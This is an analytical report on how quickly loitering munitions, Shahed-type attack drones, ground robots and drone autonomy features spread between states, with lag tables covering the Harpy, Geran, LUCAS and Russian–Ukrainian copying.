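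China has its own loitering munition, the ASN-301, but it is uncertain when the weapon was unveiled or entered service. Gettinger's *Database of One-Way Attack Drones* (2023) dates the unveiling to 2011. AIN's *China Shows New Fighters, Missiles and Drones* (2017) describes the ASN-301 as reverse-engineered from the Harpy, and reports that China showed a model at an arms fair in February 2017 and the weapon itself in a parade that July. Chinese analysts took the parade as a sign that it was already in service. But after a later exercise with a similar munition, Mandal wrote in *China conducts vehicle-launched loitering munition live-fire exercise* that the system might soon enter service, which suggests that it was not in service in 2017.

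Measured from 1991, China's lag was therefore at most eight years to owning a Harpy and 11 to a reported exercise with one. It was 20 to 26 years to showing its own equivalent, and perhaps longer to fielding one. Even with the Israeli weapon to take apart, China took at least 12 years from the purchase to show a copy. It may have been in little hurry with a hundred Harpies in stock. For a state worried about Chinese attacks on its radars, the eight-year figure matters most. The later dates show how long China remained exposed to an Israeli or American decision to withhold parts.

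Other imitators were no faster. According to Janes, Taiwan presented a production-ready weapon similar in shape to the Harpy in August 2019, 28 years after 1991. Taiwan also reportedly bought a newer Harpy model. Aviram lists Turkey, Iran and South Africa among the other countries whose industries copied or imitated the Harpy. He assumes that most of them copied its shape and the way it is used, and fitted whatever electronics they could make at home.

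### The 2020 war and the surveys

Molly Campbell of CNAS found that loitering munitions attracted significant international interest only after Azerbaijan's success with them in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, as JNS's *Israel the world leader in kamikaze drone sales, study finds* reports. In her data, Israel, the top supplier, made only 22 transfers between 1995 and 2023, while Iran made 17, the United States six and Poland four.

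Surveys of available models allow a rough check on her finding. In 2017 the Center for the Study of the Drone identified about 35 types in use or development, in eight countries. Gettinger compiled a later database for the Vertical Flight Society, an American engineering association. Published in May 2023, it lists more than 210 types from 32 countries. The two totals are not directly comparable, because about 13 per cent of the later list is historical aircraft dating back to the 1970s. Without those, the number of types rose from about 35 to about 185, roughly fivefold in six years.

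Definitions also affect the totals. Gettinger counts any expendable drone that typically has a built-in warhead and detonates on impact, whether it loiters or flies straight to a fixed point. His list includes the American Coyote, which chases other drones. European Security & Defence reserves the term "loitering munition" for weapons that can loiter, and Bode and Watts's catalogue of 24 includes only those that states had acquired.

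The database gives the year in which each maker unveiled each model, apart from two undated entries:

| Years | New models | Countries unveiling their first |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–2015 | 44 | 10 |
| 2016–2017 | 14 | 3 |
| 2018–2019 | 31 | 8 |
| 2020 | 9 | 2 |
| 2021–2022 | 96 | 7 |
| January–May 2023 | 22 | 2 |

The jump from nine models in 2020 to 45 in 2021 fits Campbell's account well, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine can't explain it because that came later. But the number of producing countries began rising too early for the 2020 war to be the cause. Eight countries, including Russia, Ukraine and the Emirates, unveiled their first model in 2018 or 2019, more than did so in the two years after the war. Some models that appeared in early 2021 must also have been in development before the fighting began in late September 2020. The low figure for 2020 may partly reflect the pandemic,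 which would have delayed some unveilings until 2021. Gettinger's list, compiled in 2023 largely from online sources, also probably misses more old projects than new ones. The war seems to have sped up a spread that was already under way.

The mix of producers changed as well. The United States and Israel accounted for nearly two-thirds of all types before 2018, but only 12 per cent of new ones in the following five years. Producers in Asia unveiled more than a third of the new models between 2018 and 2022. Indian companies have shown at least 14 models, largely because India's armed forces asked for them.

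The tenth country to produce loitering munitions unveiled its first model in 2014, 23 years after the Harpy entered service. Armed MALE drones took only 14 years to reach their tenth operator. Yet far more countries can make some kind of loitering munition than can make an armed MALE drone. Only six of the first 27 operators of armed MALE drones started with their own design, while 32 countries had shown a one-way attack drone by 2023.

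Many of those are prototypes or sales models, and even a successful product can take a long time to reach troops in large numbers. The Polish firm WB Group unveiled its Warmate in 2014, and Poland's defence ministry has been ordering it since 2017. The first very large order, for 10,000, came in May 2025, and deliveries are due to run until 2035.

### From the Shahed to the Geran and LUCAS

The Iranian Shahed spread much faster than the Harpy, and its dates are better documented. In May 2019 attackers used a small delta-winged drone against a Saudi oil pipeline, according to Binnie's *Ukraine conflict*. That September a swarm of drones of the same type badly damaged the Saudi oil installations at Abqaiq and Khurais. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* attributes the first use to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. RUSI, a British defence institute, suspects in *Russia's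 Iranian-Made UAVs* that the Houthi label was cover for Iran.

That drone was the Shahed-131. Russia bought and the United States copied the larger Shahed-136, whose first known strike hit the tanker Mercer Street off Oman on 30 July 2021. The War Zone's *Everything We Just Learned About The Fatal Iranian Drone Attack* reports that remains of a Shahed-136 had already turned up in Yemen in 2020. The table below gives the number of months from each of the two attacks to each later step.

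| Step | Date | Months after May 2019 (Shahed-131) | Months after July 2021 (Shahed-136) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia receives its first shipment | Mid-August 2022 | 39 | 13 |
| First documented Russian use | 13 September 2022 | 40 | 14 |
| Russia and Iran agree on production in Russia | About November 2022 | 42 | 16 |
| Investigators examine Russian-made wreckage | Late July 2023 | 50 | 24 |
| China shows the Feilong-300D | 2024 | 56–67 | 30–41 |
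| United States unveils LUCAS | 16 July 2025 | 74 | 48 |
| First American combat use | 28 February 2026 | 81 | 55 |

Most of Russia's lag, whether counted as 40 or 14 months, passed before it tried to get the drone. American officials first warned of a transfer in July 2022, and Russia was using the drones two months later. CSIS dates the $1.75 billion production deal to about two months after that, while Egypt Independent places it by early 2023. According to The Moscow Times (2023), the Alabuga industrial zone in Tatarstan, east of Moscow, assembled about 70 drones in March 2023 and at first used parts supplied by Iran.

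In late July 2023 Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons, examined two downed drones. Ismay (2023), in *Russia Is Replicating Iranian Drones and Using Them to Attack Ukraine*, reported that they contained materials unlike those in Iranian-made drones, and electronic modules that matched ones in other Russian drones. Russia had thus gone from its first delivery of Iranian drones to its own version, the Geran-2, in about 11 months. But Euromaidan Press' *Russia has likely started producing its domestic version of Shahed drones* (2023) reported that the "Russian-produced" drones still relied on components from at least 22 companies in at least seven countries, including the United States.

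Russia paid heavily for the speed. Leaked documents examined by Defense One (2024) suggest that Iran first asked for $375,000 per drone in licence and component fees, then accepted $193,000 each for 6,000. The documents refer to the drones as boats, so the match with the Shahed-136 is likely but not certain. CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136* reports that analysts estimate a Shahed-136 costs $20,000 to $50,000 to make. On those figures, Russia paid roughly four to ten times the production cost. In return it got a working design, initial parts and help setting up a factory.

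Russia was soon producing the drones at scale. Alabuga built the 6,000 about a year before the September 2025 deadline, Egypt Independent reports, and Ukrainian intelligence estimated that it was making more than 5,500 a month by that date. The same Ukrainian source estimated that each drone cost Russia about $200,000 in 2022 and $70,000 in 2025. Russia has also repeatedly changed the drone while using it in combat, and some Gerans now differ greatly from the Iranian original.

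Copying without a licence took years. The United States unveiled its copy 48 months after the Mercer Street attack, and Russia fielded a locally made one after 24. China took at least 12 years to turn its Harpies into a weapon of its own. Iran had no licence for the Harpy either, and CSIS describes the Shahed-131 as a copy of it with satellite navigation added. The Shahed-131 was first used in 2019, 28 years after the Harpy entered service. Iranian media showed a similar-looking drone once, in December 2014, and if that was an early version, Iran took 23 years to produce it.

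The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the licence, because Russia was also fighting a large war and was short of long-range missiles. Iran and China were under no such pressure to copy the Harpy, and neither was the United States to copy the Shahed. Russia's case shows that a seller's full cooperation and an urgent buyer can together cut the copying lag to months.

China's place in the chain is doubtful. CSIS calls the Feilong-300D a Shahed copycat, but Army Recognition's *China upgrades FAW MV3 trucks to deploy advanced ASN-301 loitering munitions* gives Feilong 300A as another name for the ASN-301, the Harpy derivative. If the 300D belongs to the same family, China may have seen how Russia used the Shahed and adapted a design it already had, copying the idea of cheap mass strikes but not the aircraft. The 2024 date is that of an air show and doesn't indicate when Chinese units will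 have the weapon.

The Shahed-131 and the early Gerans spread faster than the Harpy but were less autonomous. The Harpy searches for a radar and attacks it with no further human decision. The Shahed-131 and the early Gerans flew to coordinates that a person had entered before launch, which is why RUSI classes them as slow cruise missiles rather than loitering munitions. Iran kept the Harpy's shape but left out its ability to find targets, and the resulting weapon was cheap and easy to produce. The short lags in this chain, like those for armed MALE drones, are therefore much stronger evidence about how fast hardware spreads than about how fast autonomy does.

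### Why the United States took more than six years

American engineers had the skill to build long-range attack drones, since the country had worked on this kind of weapon since 1973 and had used Switchblades since 2012. In 2026, Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, announced the first use of one-way attack drones in its history. Given the earlier use of Switchblades, it must have meant long-range drones. The War Zone's *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat* (2026) quotes an American official as saying that the military had "got hold of" a Shahed and reverse-engineered it. The result, LUCAS (the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System), came from SpektreWorks, a small company in Arizona, and costs about $35,000. It may not fully match the Shahed-136. The published range of a related SpektreWorks target drone is about a third of the Shahed-136's,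 though the combat version may differ.

Washington may have seen no need for such a drone before then, and the 81 months from May 2019 to February 2026 allow a partial test of that explanation. It is convincing for the first 40 months, before Russia began using Shaheds in Ukraine. The United States could already hit fixed targets at long range with aircraft and Tomahawk missiles, and at about $2 million each the Tomahawks were affordable for the few hundred targets of a short campaign. The attack on Abqaiq showed American planners a threat to defend against, but not obviously a weapon they lacked.

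The answer fits the next 34 months much less well. From September 2022, Russia showed every week what large numbers of cheap long-range drones could do to air defences and power stations. The Pentagon's budget request for 2024 included about $622 million for one-way attack drones, 85 per cent more than the year before, but Gettinger describes those projects as ranging from hand-carried types to ones for vehicles and aircraft. LUCAS began as a stand-in for the Shahed in training, according to Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran*. The Americans first copied the Shahed to practise shooting it down, and only later decided to use the copy as a weapon.

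LUCAS was in combat seven months after its unveiling. SpektreWorks showed it at the Pentagon in July 2025, just as Pete Hegseth, the department's head, was ordering the services to buy cheap drones quickly. In August the Air Force sought an exact replica of the Shahed-136. A squadron was in the Middle East by December, and a Navy ship test-launched a LUCAS that month. Stone, Jeans and Roulette, reporting for Reuters, contrast this with the years the Pentagon usually takes. Defence officials credited the pace to lessons from Ukraine.

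Money was not the obstacle to an American copy of the Shahed-136. In The War Zone's *How America's Shahed-136 Clone Became An Indispensable Weapon Of War*, a former Pentagon official who had backed the project called the sum "really small" by the standards of the defence budget. The interviewer cited a Wall Street Journal report that the copy, LUCAS, was still a mock-up when officials chose it over more mature systems. If so, other companies had more developed long-range drones that the Pentagon had not bought. Hegseth blamed an "instinctive risk-aversion" in the military in a memo, according to Defense Acquisition's *LUCAS*. Bloomberg Government's *US Deploys Cheap Attack Drone Copied From Iranian Technology* (2025) called the deployment a tacit recognition that American industry had lagged behind poorer adversaries.

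Roughly the first half of the delay therefore came from the United States seeing no need for the weapon. For most of the rest, the need was visible but the institution was slow to act. Once senior officials wanted the weapon, the remaining work took less than a year. An observer who judged American ability by the drones in service in 2024 would have badly underestimated how fast the United States could produce one. The date of first combat use also depended on when war began, because LUCAS had already been in the region for about three months by then.

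### Armed groups

For some non-state groups the lag was close to zero, because a state supplied the weapon. If the Houthis launched the 2019 attacks, they used the Shahed-131 before Iran had publicly admitted its existence. RUSI explains that a UN arms embargo from 2015 gave Iran a reason to pretend that the Houthis had designed the drones themselves. By early 2024 the Houthis were also firing the larger Shahed-136 at merchant ships in the Red Sea.

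The Lebanese armed group Hezbollah and Shia militias in Iraq also attacked Israel with loitering munitions in 2024, mostly Iranian types. Aviram notes that Iran and its allies usually launched one to five at a time, every few days, apart from the roughly 170 that Iran sent in April 2024. He thinks part of their appeal is that a drone that flies to satellite coordinates takes little expertise to operate. The United States has also armed an allied force with loitering munitions, on a smaller scale, supplying about 150 Switchblades to the Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led force that it backed in Syria's civil war.

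## How far have ground robots spread?

Uncrewed ground vehicles have the longest history of the three classes of weapon, but for most of it few armies wanted them. The Soviet Union sent radio-controlled tanks into battle in the winter of 1939–40. Eighty years later, *Unmanned on the ground* (Alexander, 2020) reported that nearly 100 countries had developed or acquired aerial drones over two decades, while land systems had largely not kept pace. Ukraine and Russia now use thousands of ground robots, mostly to carry supplies, and people steer nearly all of them.

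### Why the dates are poor

Nobody appears to have published a country-by-country record of ground robots comparable to the Drone Wars list or Gettinger's database. Catalogues such as Army Recognition's *Unmanned Ground Vehicles* describe models but don't record who used them or when. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium considers aerial drones almost impossible to track, and ground robots leave fewer traces. An armed MALE drone needs a runway and usually a contract between governments, and it shows up in satellite images. But a robot on tracks fits in a van, and a brigade can buy one from a workshop with its own money.

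The category of ground robots is loose, covering bomb-disposal robots, mine-clearing machines, border patrol cars, supply carts and machine guns on tracks. The date of first use depends on which of these count. It could be 1939 for the Soviet remote-controlled tanks, 1972 for the British Army's bomb-disposal robot in Northern Ireland, or 2007 for the first armed American robots in Iraq. Many armies have also bought one or two vehicles for trials and gone no further. The estimates below therefore come from individual cases, and they count a vehicle as in operational use only once troops have taken it to a war, a real patrol or a live minefield, not an exercise.

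### Teletanks and Goliaths

The Soviet machines, called teletanks, were ordinary light tanks fitted with radio control. According to *Железные пехотинцы* (2026), a history of ground robots in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, some blew up Finnish bunkers, but others got stuck on granite obstacles. In late February 1940, teletanks carrying more than two tonnes of explosive got past the obstacles, but Finnish anti-tank guns stopped them just short of the target. The last documented use came in February 1942 at Sevastopol, where two of six remotely controlled tankettes reached their targets and exploded.

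The operators received no picture from the vehicle and no data on its condition, and they could not aim machine-gun fire. The radio had a range of 500 to 1,000 metres, less in bad weather. After Germany invaded, the Red Army removed the radio gear and sent the tanks to the front with crews.

Germany's Goliath, a small tracked demolition charge that a soldier steered through a trailing cable, entered combat in 1942. German engineers had copied it in about two years from a French prototype that their army recovered after the fall of France. Germany built more than 7,000, but they were slow, expensive for a single-use weapon, and useless if the cable was cut.

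Российская газета says the idea then took eighty years to catch on. That is fair for assault and supply vehicles but not for remote driving in general, since bomb-disposal teams relied on it for decades. In that job the operator is close by, the vehicle is in view or has a camera, and it is usually not under fire.

### Cases before the mass use in Ukraine

| Vehicle | Date | Control | Use in war |
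|---|---|---|---|
| SWORDS (United States) | 2007, three sent to Iraq | Remote | Deployed armed, apparently never fired |
| Guardium (Israel) | About 2008, Gaza border | Preset routes, with an operator able to take over | Patrols |
| Uran-6 (Russia) | 2014, Chechnya and Ingushetia; 2016, Syria | Remote | Mine clearance |
| Uran-9 (Russia) | 2018, Syria | Remote | Combat trials |
| THeMIS (Estonia) | 2019, Mali | Mainly remote | Carried supplies |
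| Sharp Claw 1 (China) | About 2020, reported in service | Remote | None known |
| Robotic Combat Vehicle (United States) | 2020–2025, prototypes | Mainly remote | None |

Early on, Israel went furthest towards autonomy, largely because its robots patrolled borders, where a vehicle drives the same prepared track along a fence every day. The Guardium could follow such a track by itself while someone watched from a control room. Israel later replaced the Guardium with uncrewed pickup trucks, and in 2021 it showed the Jaguar, a patrol robot with a machine gun that a remote operator fires.

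The Uran-9, which carries a cannon and anti-tank missiles, is the best-documented failure. Russia tried it in Syria in 2018, and Russian military researchers later reported that operators could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away among low buildings. The link dropped many times, twice for as long as an hour and a half, and the gun and sights also had problems. Russia still accepted it into service the following year, so it would be counted as a success if entry into service were the measure.

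The unarmed Uran-6 did better. Army Recognition calls it a Russian version of a Croatian mine-clearing robot and says operators can control it from up to a kilometre away. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reports that two Uran-6s cleared more than 80,000 square metres of farmland in the North Caucasus in 2014 and destroyed 50 explosive objects. It says others later worked in Palmyra, Aleppo and Deir ez-Zor.

Exports of the Estonian THeMIS are the closest thing to a record of how ground robots have spread from one supplier. Milrem Robotics has sold it to more than a dozen countries, though many of them took only a few for experiments. Ukraine received its first in 2022. A count of THeMIS customers would make ground robots look about as widespread as armed drones were in 2016, but it would greatly overstate how much they are used.

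The United States had armed robots in Iraq in 2007 and then did little with them. In 2025 the Army cancelled its Robotic Combat Vehicle programme, a planned family of uncrewed fighting vehicles that soldiers would control from a crewed one. *FUTURE WARFARE*, a survey by the trade site Robot Today, puts the price at $3 million a vehicle and reports that the Army is starting over. It also reports that Chinese troops use $3,000 robot dogs in urban-warfare exercises. Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia in 2024. There is no good evidence that China has used an armed ground robot in combat.

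### Mass use, 2024 to 2026

Russia and Ukraine both tried armed ground robots in 2024. In March, Russian troops sent several tracked robots with grenade launchers into an attack near Avdiivka, and Ukrainian drones destroyed them. In December, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with ground and aerial drones and no infantry. *TerMIT Drone and the Future of Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Ukraine*, from Ukraine's Arms Monitor, reports that in July 2025 Ukrainian forces made the first documented capture of soldiers by aerial and ground drones alone.

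Supply work turned these experiments into a mass technology. Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) explains that small Russian attack drones had made the area near the front too dangerous for trucks and ambulances. ITC.ua's *Performing tasks on the front lines without putting people at risk* traces the TerMIT, one of the main Ukrainian models, to early 2024, when friends in a tank brigade asked its future manufacturer for automated transport. Farrell reports that almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a ground-robot company or battalion.

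Ukraine's official monthly count of ground robot missions rose fourfold from 7,511 in January 2026 to 31,398 in October, or about 1,000 a day. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* gives the figure for August. Part of the rise may come from better logging, because units earn points for each successful mission they log and can spend them on equipment. The count leaves out failed missions.

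*Тисячі роботизованих комплексів уже в підрозділах* (2026), in the government newspaper Урядовий кур’єр, reports that Ukraine's state procurement agency has contracted more than 22,000 vehicles for 2026. *Закупівлі зросли майже вдвічі*, on the Ukrainian business site Delo.ua, says this is almost twice the 2025 total, which implies a little over 11,000 that year. Robot Today reports that Ukraine fielded 15,000 in 2025. The two figures are compatible if brigades and charities bought the rest, but nobody has published a breakdown.

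Lenta.ru's *Наземные роботы ВС России доставили свыше 25 тысяч тонн грузов* (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Vladimir Konovalov, chief of staff of the Russian forces' logistics branch, as saying that ground robots had delivered over 25,000 tonnes in 2026 by 20 November, and that the volume had grown 2.1 times. Ukraine counts missions rather than tonnes, so the comparison is rough. If we assume an average run carries 100 to 300 kilograms, the Russian total comes to 8,000 to 24,000 runs a month. Ukraine's monthly count ranged from 7,500 to 31,000 over the same period. By this estimate, Russia is operating on a similar scale, probably somewhat behind.

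Ukrainian claims of Russian robots hit or destroyed offer a rough check, though they conflict. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that claim alongside the General Staff's separate tally of 3,213 since the invasion began in 2022. Some of the robots that were hit may have survived, which could explain part of the difference. Even allowing generously for exaggeration, either number means that Russia has fielded thousands.

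The delay between the two sides depends on the job. Russia was not behind in using armed robots for assaults and may have been first. For supply, if Konovalov was comparing full years, his growth figure implies that Russian robots hauled roughly 12,000 tonnes of cargo in 2025, the year Ukraine's purchases took off. That suggests a delay of under a year. For evacuating the wounded, Звезда's *Подразделения эвакуации получат НРТК в полном объеме до конца 2026 года* (2026), from the Russian defence ministry's television channel, reports that the first specialised robots reached Russian troops in late 2025 and that units will have their full complement by the end of 2026. Ukrainian brigades were moving casualties on robots in 2024, so Russia trailed by a year or more. A fair estimate of the delay across all three jobs is zero to 18 months.

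Commercial parts helped keep the delay short. *Kurier UGV* (2026), by the Ukrainian volunteer investigators InformNapalm, traces Chinese electronics and batteries to the developers of the Kurier, a widely used Russian ground robot.

### How much of it is remote driving?

Neither government publishes the share of missions that vehicles drive by themselves, but judging from the reporting, it is almost certainly tiny. Российская газета describes Russian operators steering with joysticks and touchscreens while they watch live video, connected by optical fibre, radio or mobile networks. In August, Lenta.ru's *Российским боевым «Курьером» поуправляют со смартфона* (2026) announced an improvement to the armed Kurier that lets operators control it by smartphone. Some Russian vehicles can navigate automatically, but only as a fallback when they lose the signal, by returning to a set point or continuing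 along a preset route.

In Ukraine, long self-driving missions by ground robots were still news in late 2026. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a National Guard robot that drove almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, along a route that troops had scanned beforehand, while its crew watched for mines and Russian drones. Days later, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reported a mission that Tencore, the TerMIT's maker, calls the first of its kind in the world. In an interview published in November, the company had said only that an earlier mission, in the summer, was "maybe" the first.

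Armed missions are rare too. Tencore had delivered more than 4,000 vehicles by July 2026, when it told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles*, that "a very small number" of them were fighting. In the largest robot assault on record, Ukraine reportedly sent 28 armed vehicles to attack near Lyman around the start of November. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosive charges among their loads. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Russian drones defeated the attack. If each vehicle counts as one mission, the assault made up less than a thousandth of Ukraine's ground robot missions in a typical autumn month.

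### Why driving is harder than flying

An aircraft above the treetops has almost nothing to hit, so its autopilot can follow a line between two coordinates, and an error of ten metres rarely matters. A ground vehicle, however, has to assess every metre of ground in front of it. Tall grass may hide a ditch, and a puddle may be two centimetres deep or a metre deep. The vehicle's cameras sit low, so they detect a hole only when the vehicle is nearly in it. Shelling also changes the ground, so a scanned route like Mukhina's stays accurate for only a limited time.

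The radio link is worse on the ground as well. Ignoring obstacles, the greatest distance in kilometres at which two antennas can keep in line of sight by radio is roughly

d ≈ 4.1 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in metres. With a four-metre mast for the operator, an aircraft at 3,000 metres can stay in contact out to about 230 kilometres. A robot with a one-metre antenna manages about 12 on perfectly flat ground, and trees, buildings and folds in the land cut that much further, as the Uran-9's operators found. Optical fibre avoids the problem until something severs it. A satellite terminal or a relay drone overhead also works, at the price of another machine that the enemy can jam or shoot down.

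Autonomy is the obvious solution when a ground robot has a bad control link, but it has to work without help when the driving is hardest. A drone that loses its signal can climb or fly home, but a ground robot that slides into a crater is stuck until someone sends a second robot or a soldier to pull it out. Sending a soldier brings back the risk that the robot was meant to remove.

Ground robots have improved, but slowly. DARPA held a desert race for driverless cars in 2004, and the best entrant covered less than 12 kilometres of a course of about 230. Five vehicles finished the next year's race. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* reports that vehicles in the agency's RACER programme have since driven over complex off-road terrain at useful speeds without GPS or a mapped route. In October 2025 they took part in a demonstration of breaching obstacles with Army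 engineers, who were not under fire. It therefore took about twenty years to go from a driverless car that could finish a known desert course to one that could cross unfamiliar ground for soldiers.

### Lag estimates

Counting from the armed American robots in Iraq in 2007, Russia took seven years to follow with a remotely driven vehicle if the unarmed Uran-6 counts, and 11 if only an armed vehicle does. China's reportedly entered service after about 13 years, with no combat use. A lag of 7 to 13 years is a reasonable estimate for a major rival, but it is weak evidence of how hard the robots were to copy, because the United States made little use of its own and rivals saw no success to imitate.

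The lags are very different when measured from the start of mass use in Ukraine. Russia's was between zero and 18 months. No other country has reached mass use, so their lags already exceed a year and are still growing. *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* (Szondy, 2026) describes an exercise in Kenya in which the British Army connected ground robots to its digital targeting network for the first time, using two robots.

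Too few autonomous combat vehicles, meaning ones that find and attack targets without a person choosing them, exist to estimate how quickly rivals copy them. The American examples are still experiments. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a DARPA trial in which four vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats. Joint Base San Antonio describes soldiers trying out the ULTRA, a self-driving off-road vehicle that can carry about 450 kilograms and costs less than a tenth as much as a crewed fighting vehicle. If Tencore's account is right, self-driving supply vehicles were first used at the front no earlier than the summer of 2026, which is too recent to measure how long rivals take to copy them.

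## How quickly do Russia and Ukraine copy each other?

Where good dates exist, Russia and Ukraine have usually copied and fielded each other's drone technology within about 18 months. The lag for ground robots was similar, at zero to 18 months. By contrast, Russia took 19 years to follow the United States with an armed medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drone.

An army can end a rival's advantage by copying a weapon (fielding an equivalent) or by countering it (making it less useful). For example, an army with no drones can still counter radio-controlled drones by jamming them. News reports often describe both copying and countering as catching up. The diffusion lag measures only copying, so countering has to be measured separately, as the time from a weapon's first large-scale use until the defender has removed a stated share of its effect.

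### Copying in both directions

| Technology | First side to use it | The other side | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person-view attack drones | Ukraine, 2022 | Russia, in volume during 2023 | About a year |
| Long-range attack drones in volume | Russia, September 2022 | Ukraine, first strikes December 2022, sustained campaign from early 2024 | 3 months to first use, about 16 to scale |
| Machine-vision terminal guidance | Russia, mid to late 2023 | Ukraine, demonstrated March 2024 | 4–9 months |
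| Fibre-optic control | Russia, mid-2024 | Ukraine, still behind in production in June 2025 | 1–2 years to scale |
| Interceptor drones | Ukraine, 2025, at scale in 2026 | Russia, no firm date | Unknown |
| Mesh radio on long-range drones | Russia, summer 2025 | Ukraine, no firm date | Unknown |
| Drones that select their own targets | Russia, probably by May 2025 | Ukraine, reported tests by August 2026 | Up to 15 months |

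First-person-view (FPV) drones are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers into a target while watching live video from the drone. Their dates are the least precise in the table. Ukrainian volunteers were flying them in combat in 2022, and Russia was using them in volume about a year later, by the second half of 2023. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes a production centre that the Russian defence ministry set up in occupied Donetsk in late 2023. The centre's drones were cheap but ineffective because they were vulnerable to Ukrainian jamming.

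Russia took the lead in fibre-optic drones, which trail a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands, so jamming cannot cut the link. They caused Ukrainian forces serious trouble from mid-2024, and ISW found Ukraine still racing to match Russian production in June 2025. A year later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* listed fibre-optic guidance among Ukraine's usual methods. Armies had used wire-guided weapons for decades, so Ukraine had little to discover, and most of the delay probably came from production.

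Ukraine took a different route to long-range strikes. In December 2022, three months after first using Shaheds against Ukraine, Russia accused Ukraine of hitting two airbases deep inside Russia with Soviet-made jet drones. Ukraine began a sustained campaign against Russian oil refineries in early 2024. New designs took Ukraine longer than the Shahed took Russia. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that Ukraine designed its Bars missile-drone in 2024 and had it in mass production by April 2026. Russia, with Iran's help, had needed about 11 months to go from importing Shaheds to making its own.

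Ukraine led in interceptors, small drones that chase and destroy other drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that they proved effective in combat in 2025 and began to work at scale in 2026. Interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55 per cent from February to March, and by May interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russia's best-documented response was to build drones that could outrun the interceptors.

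Mesh radio lets drones relay signals for one another, so a pilot in Russia can steer a drone over Kyiv through a chain of aircraft. Russia began fitting Chinese mesh radios to its Geran drones in summer 2025, and all versions had them by early 2026. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, reports that in early February 2026 SpaceX blocked the unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces were using. The timing suggests that this did little to hamper the Geran, because Russia already had a substitute. Michael Bohnert of the research organisation RAND told Moroziuk that mesh is "a 15-year-old consumer technology" and that the hard part is making it work over long distances between moving aircraft. Ukraine has had less reason to copy it, since its forces can use Starlink along the front.

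At least one Ukrainian lead has lasted much longer. Ukraine's Delta software combines reports from drones, satellites, cameras and reconnaissance units into one shared picture of the battlefield. Ukrainians had been developing such systems for many years when, in May 2025, Russian media described a Russian project to combine air, space and drone data, which was still a draft concept. Engineers can learn a lot about how to build a drone from a captured one, but they can't recover from wreckage the servers, data and unit habits that Delta depends on.

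### How autonomy spread in the air

A weapon can navigate without satellites by comparing what its camera sees with stored pictures of the ground, as American Tomahawk missiles did in the 1980s. The Molfar Intelligence Institute and the news site AIN, both Ukrainian, trace the Russian version in their 2026 study *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"). The unit that does this on a Russian cruise missile weighs about 20 kilograms, but a commercial computer the size of a credit card can now do the same job. Russia fits one to its newest Geran drones and to the small Molniya drone. Image matching took four decades to reach cheap drones, then spread to several Russian types within a few years.

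Both sides had good reason to want autonomous navigation. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that it raised the share of Ukrainian drones that engaged their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. CSIS adds that precision was not very high, and that Ukrainian forces were content with hits within a reasonable radius. The share rose because the drones no longer needed a steady radio link or a skilled pilot.

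Machine-vision terminal guidance, in which an operator picks a target and the drone locks on to its image, spread within months but took far longer to work well. Russia introduced it on the Lancet-3 loitering munition in mid to late 2023. In February 2024 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, promised a Ukrainian equivalent soon, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated machine-vision drones in March. The Russian version was still unreliable. Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet locking on to an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris.

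Ukrainian developers had similar trouble. One who had tested such drones for almost two years told an interviewer in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw", lost moving targets and could not recognise anything from 500 metres away. Meanwhile, both armies turned to fibre-optic drones because these solved the jamming problem without software. ISW judged in June 2025 that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. By August 2026 both were using automatic lock-on at scale, according to *NYT* (2026), the Russian news site Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation. The copying lag was therefore four to nine months, but both sides took roughly two to three years to adopt the technology at scale.

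The next step is for drones to find targets by themselves. Russian work on this goes back to at least 2023, when a co-founder of the drone maker Albatros told the defence ministry about talks with an AI team over guidance for FPV drones. On 18 May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert reported that Russian drones were flying in groups of up to six, with differently coloured wings so they could recognise one another. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day. The drones detected and selected targets themselves, and no operator had to approve the strike.

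CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 report by Kateryna Bondar, describes a drone with similar markings, the V2U, and concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. It bases this on Ukrainian analysis of captured V2Us, which lacked the communication parts an operator would need but carried a computer able to run recognition software. The analysis is good evidence that nobody was steering the drones, but weaker evidence about how well they chose targets. Bondar notes that Russia kept using them despite civilian casualties.

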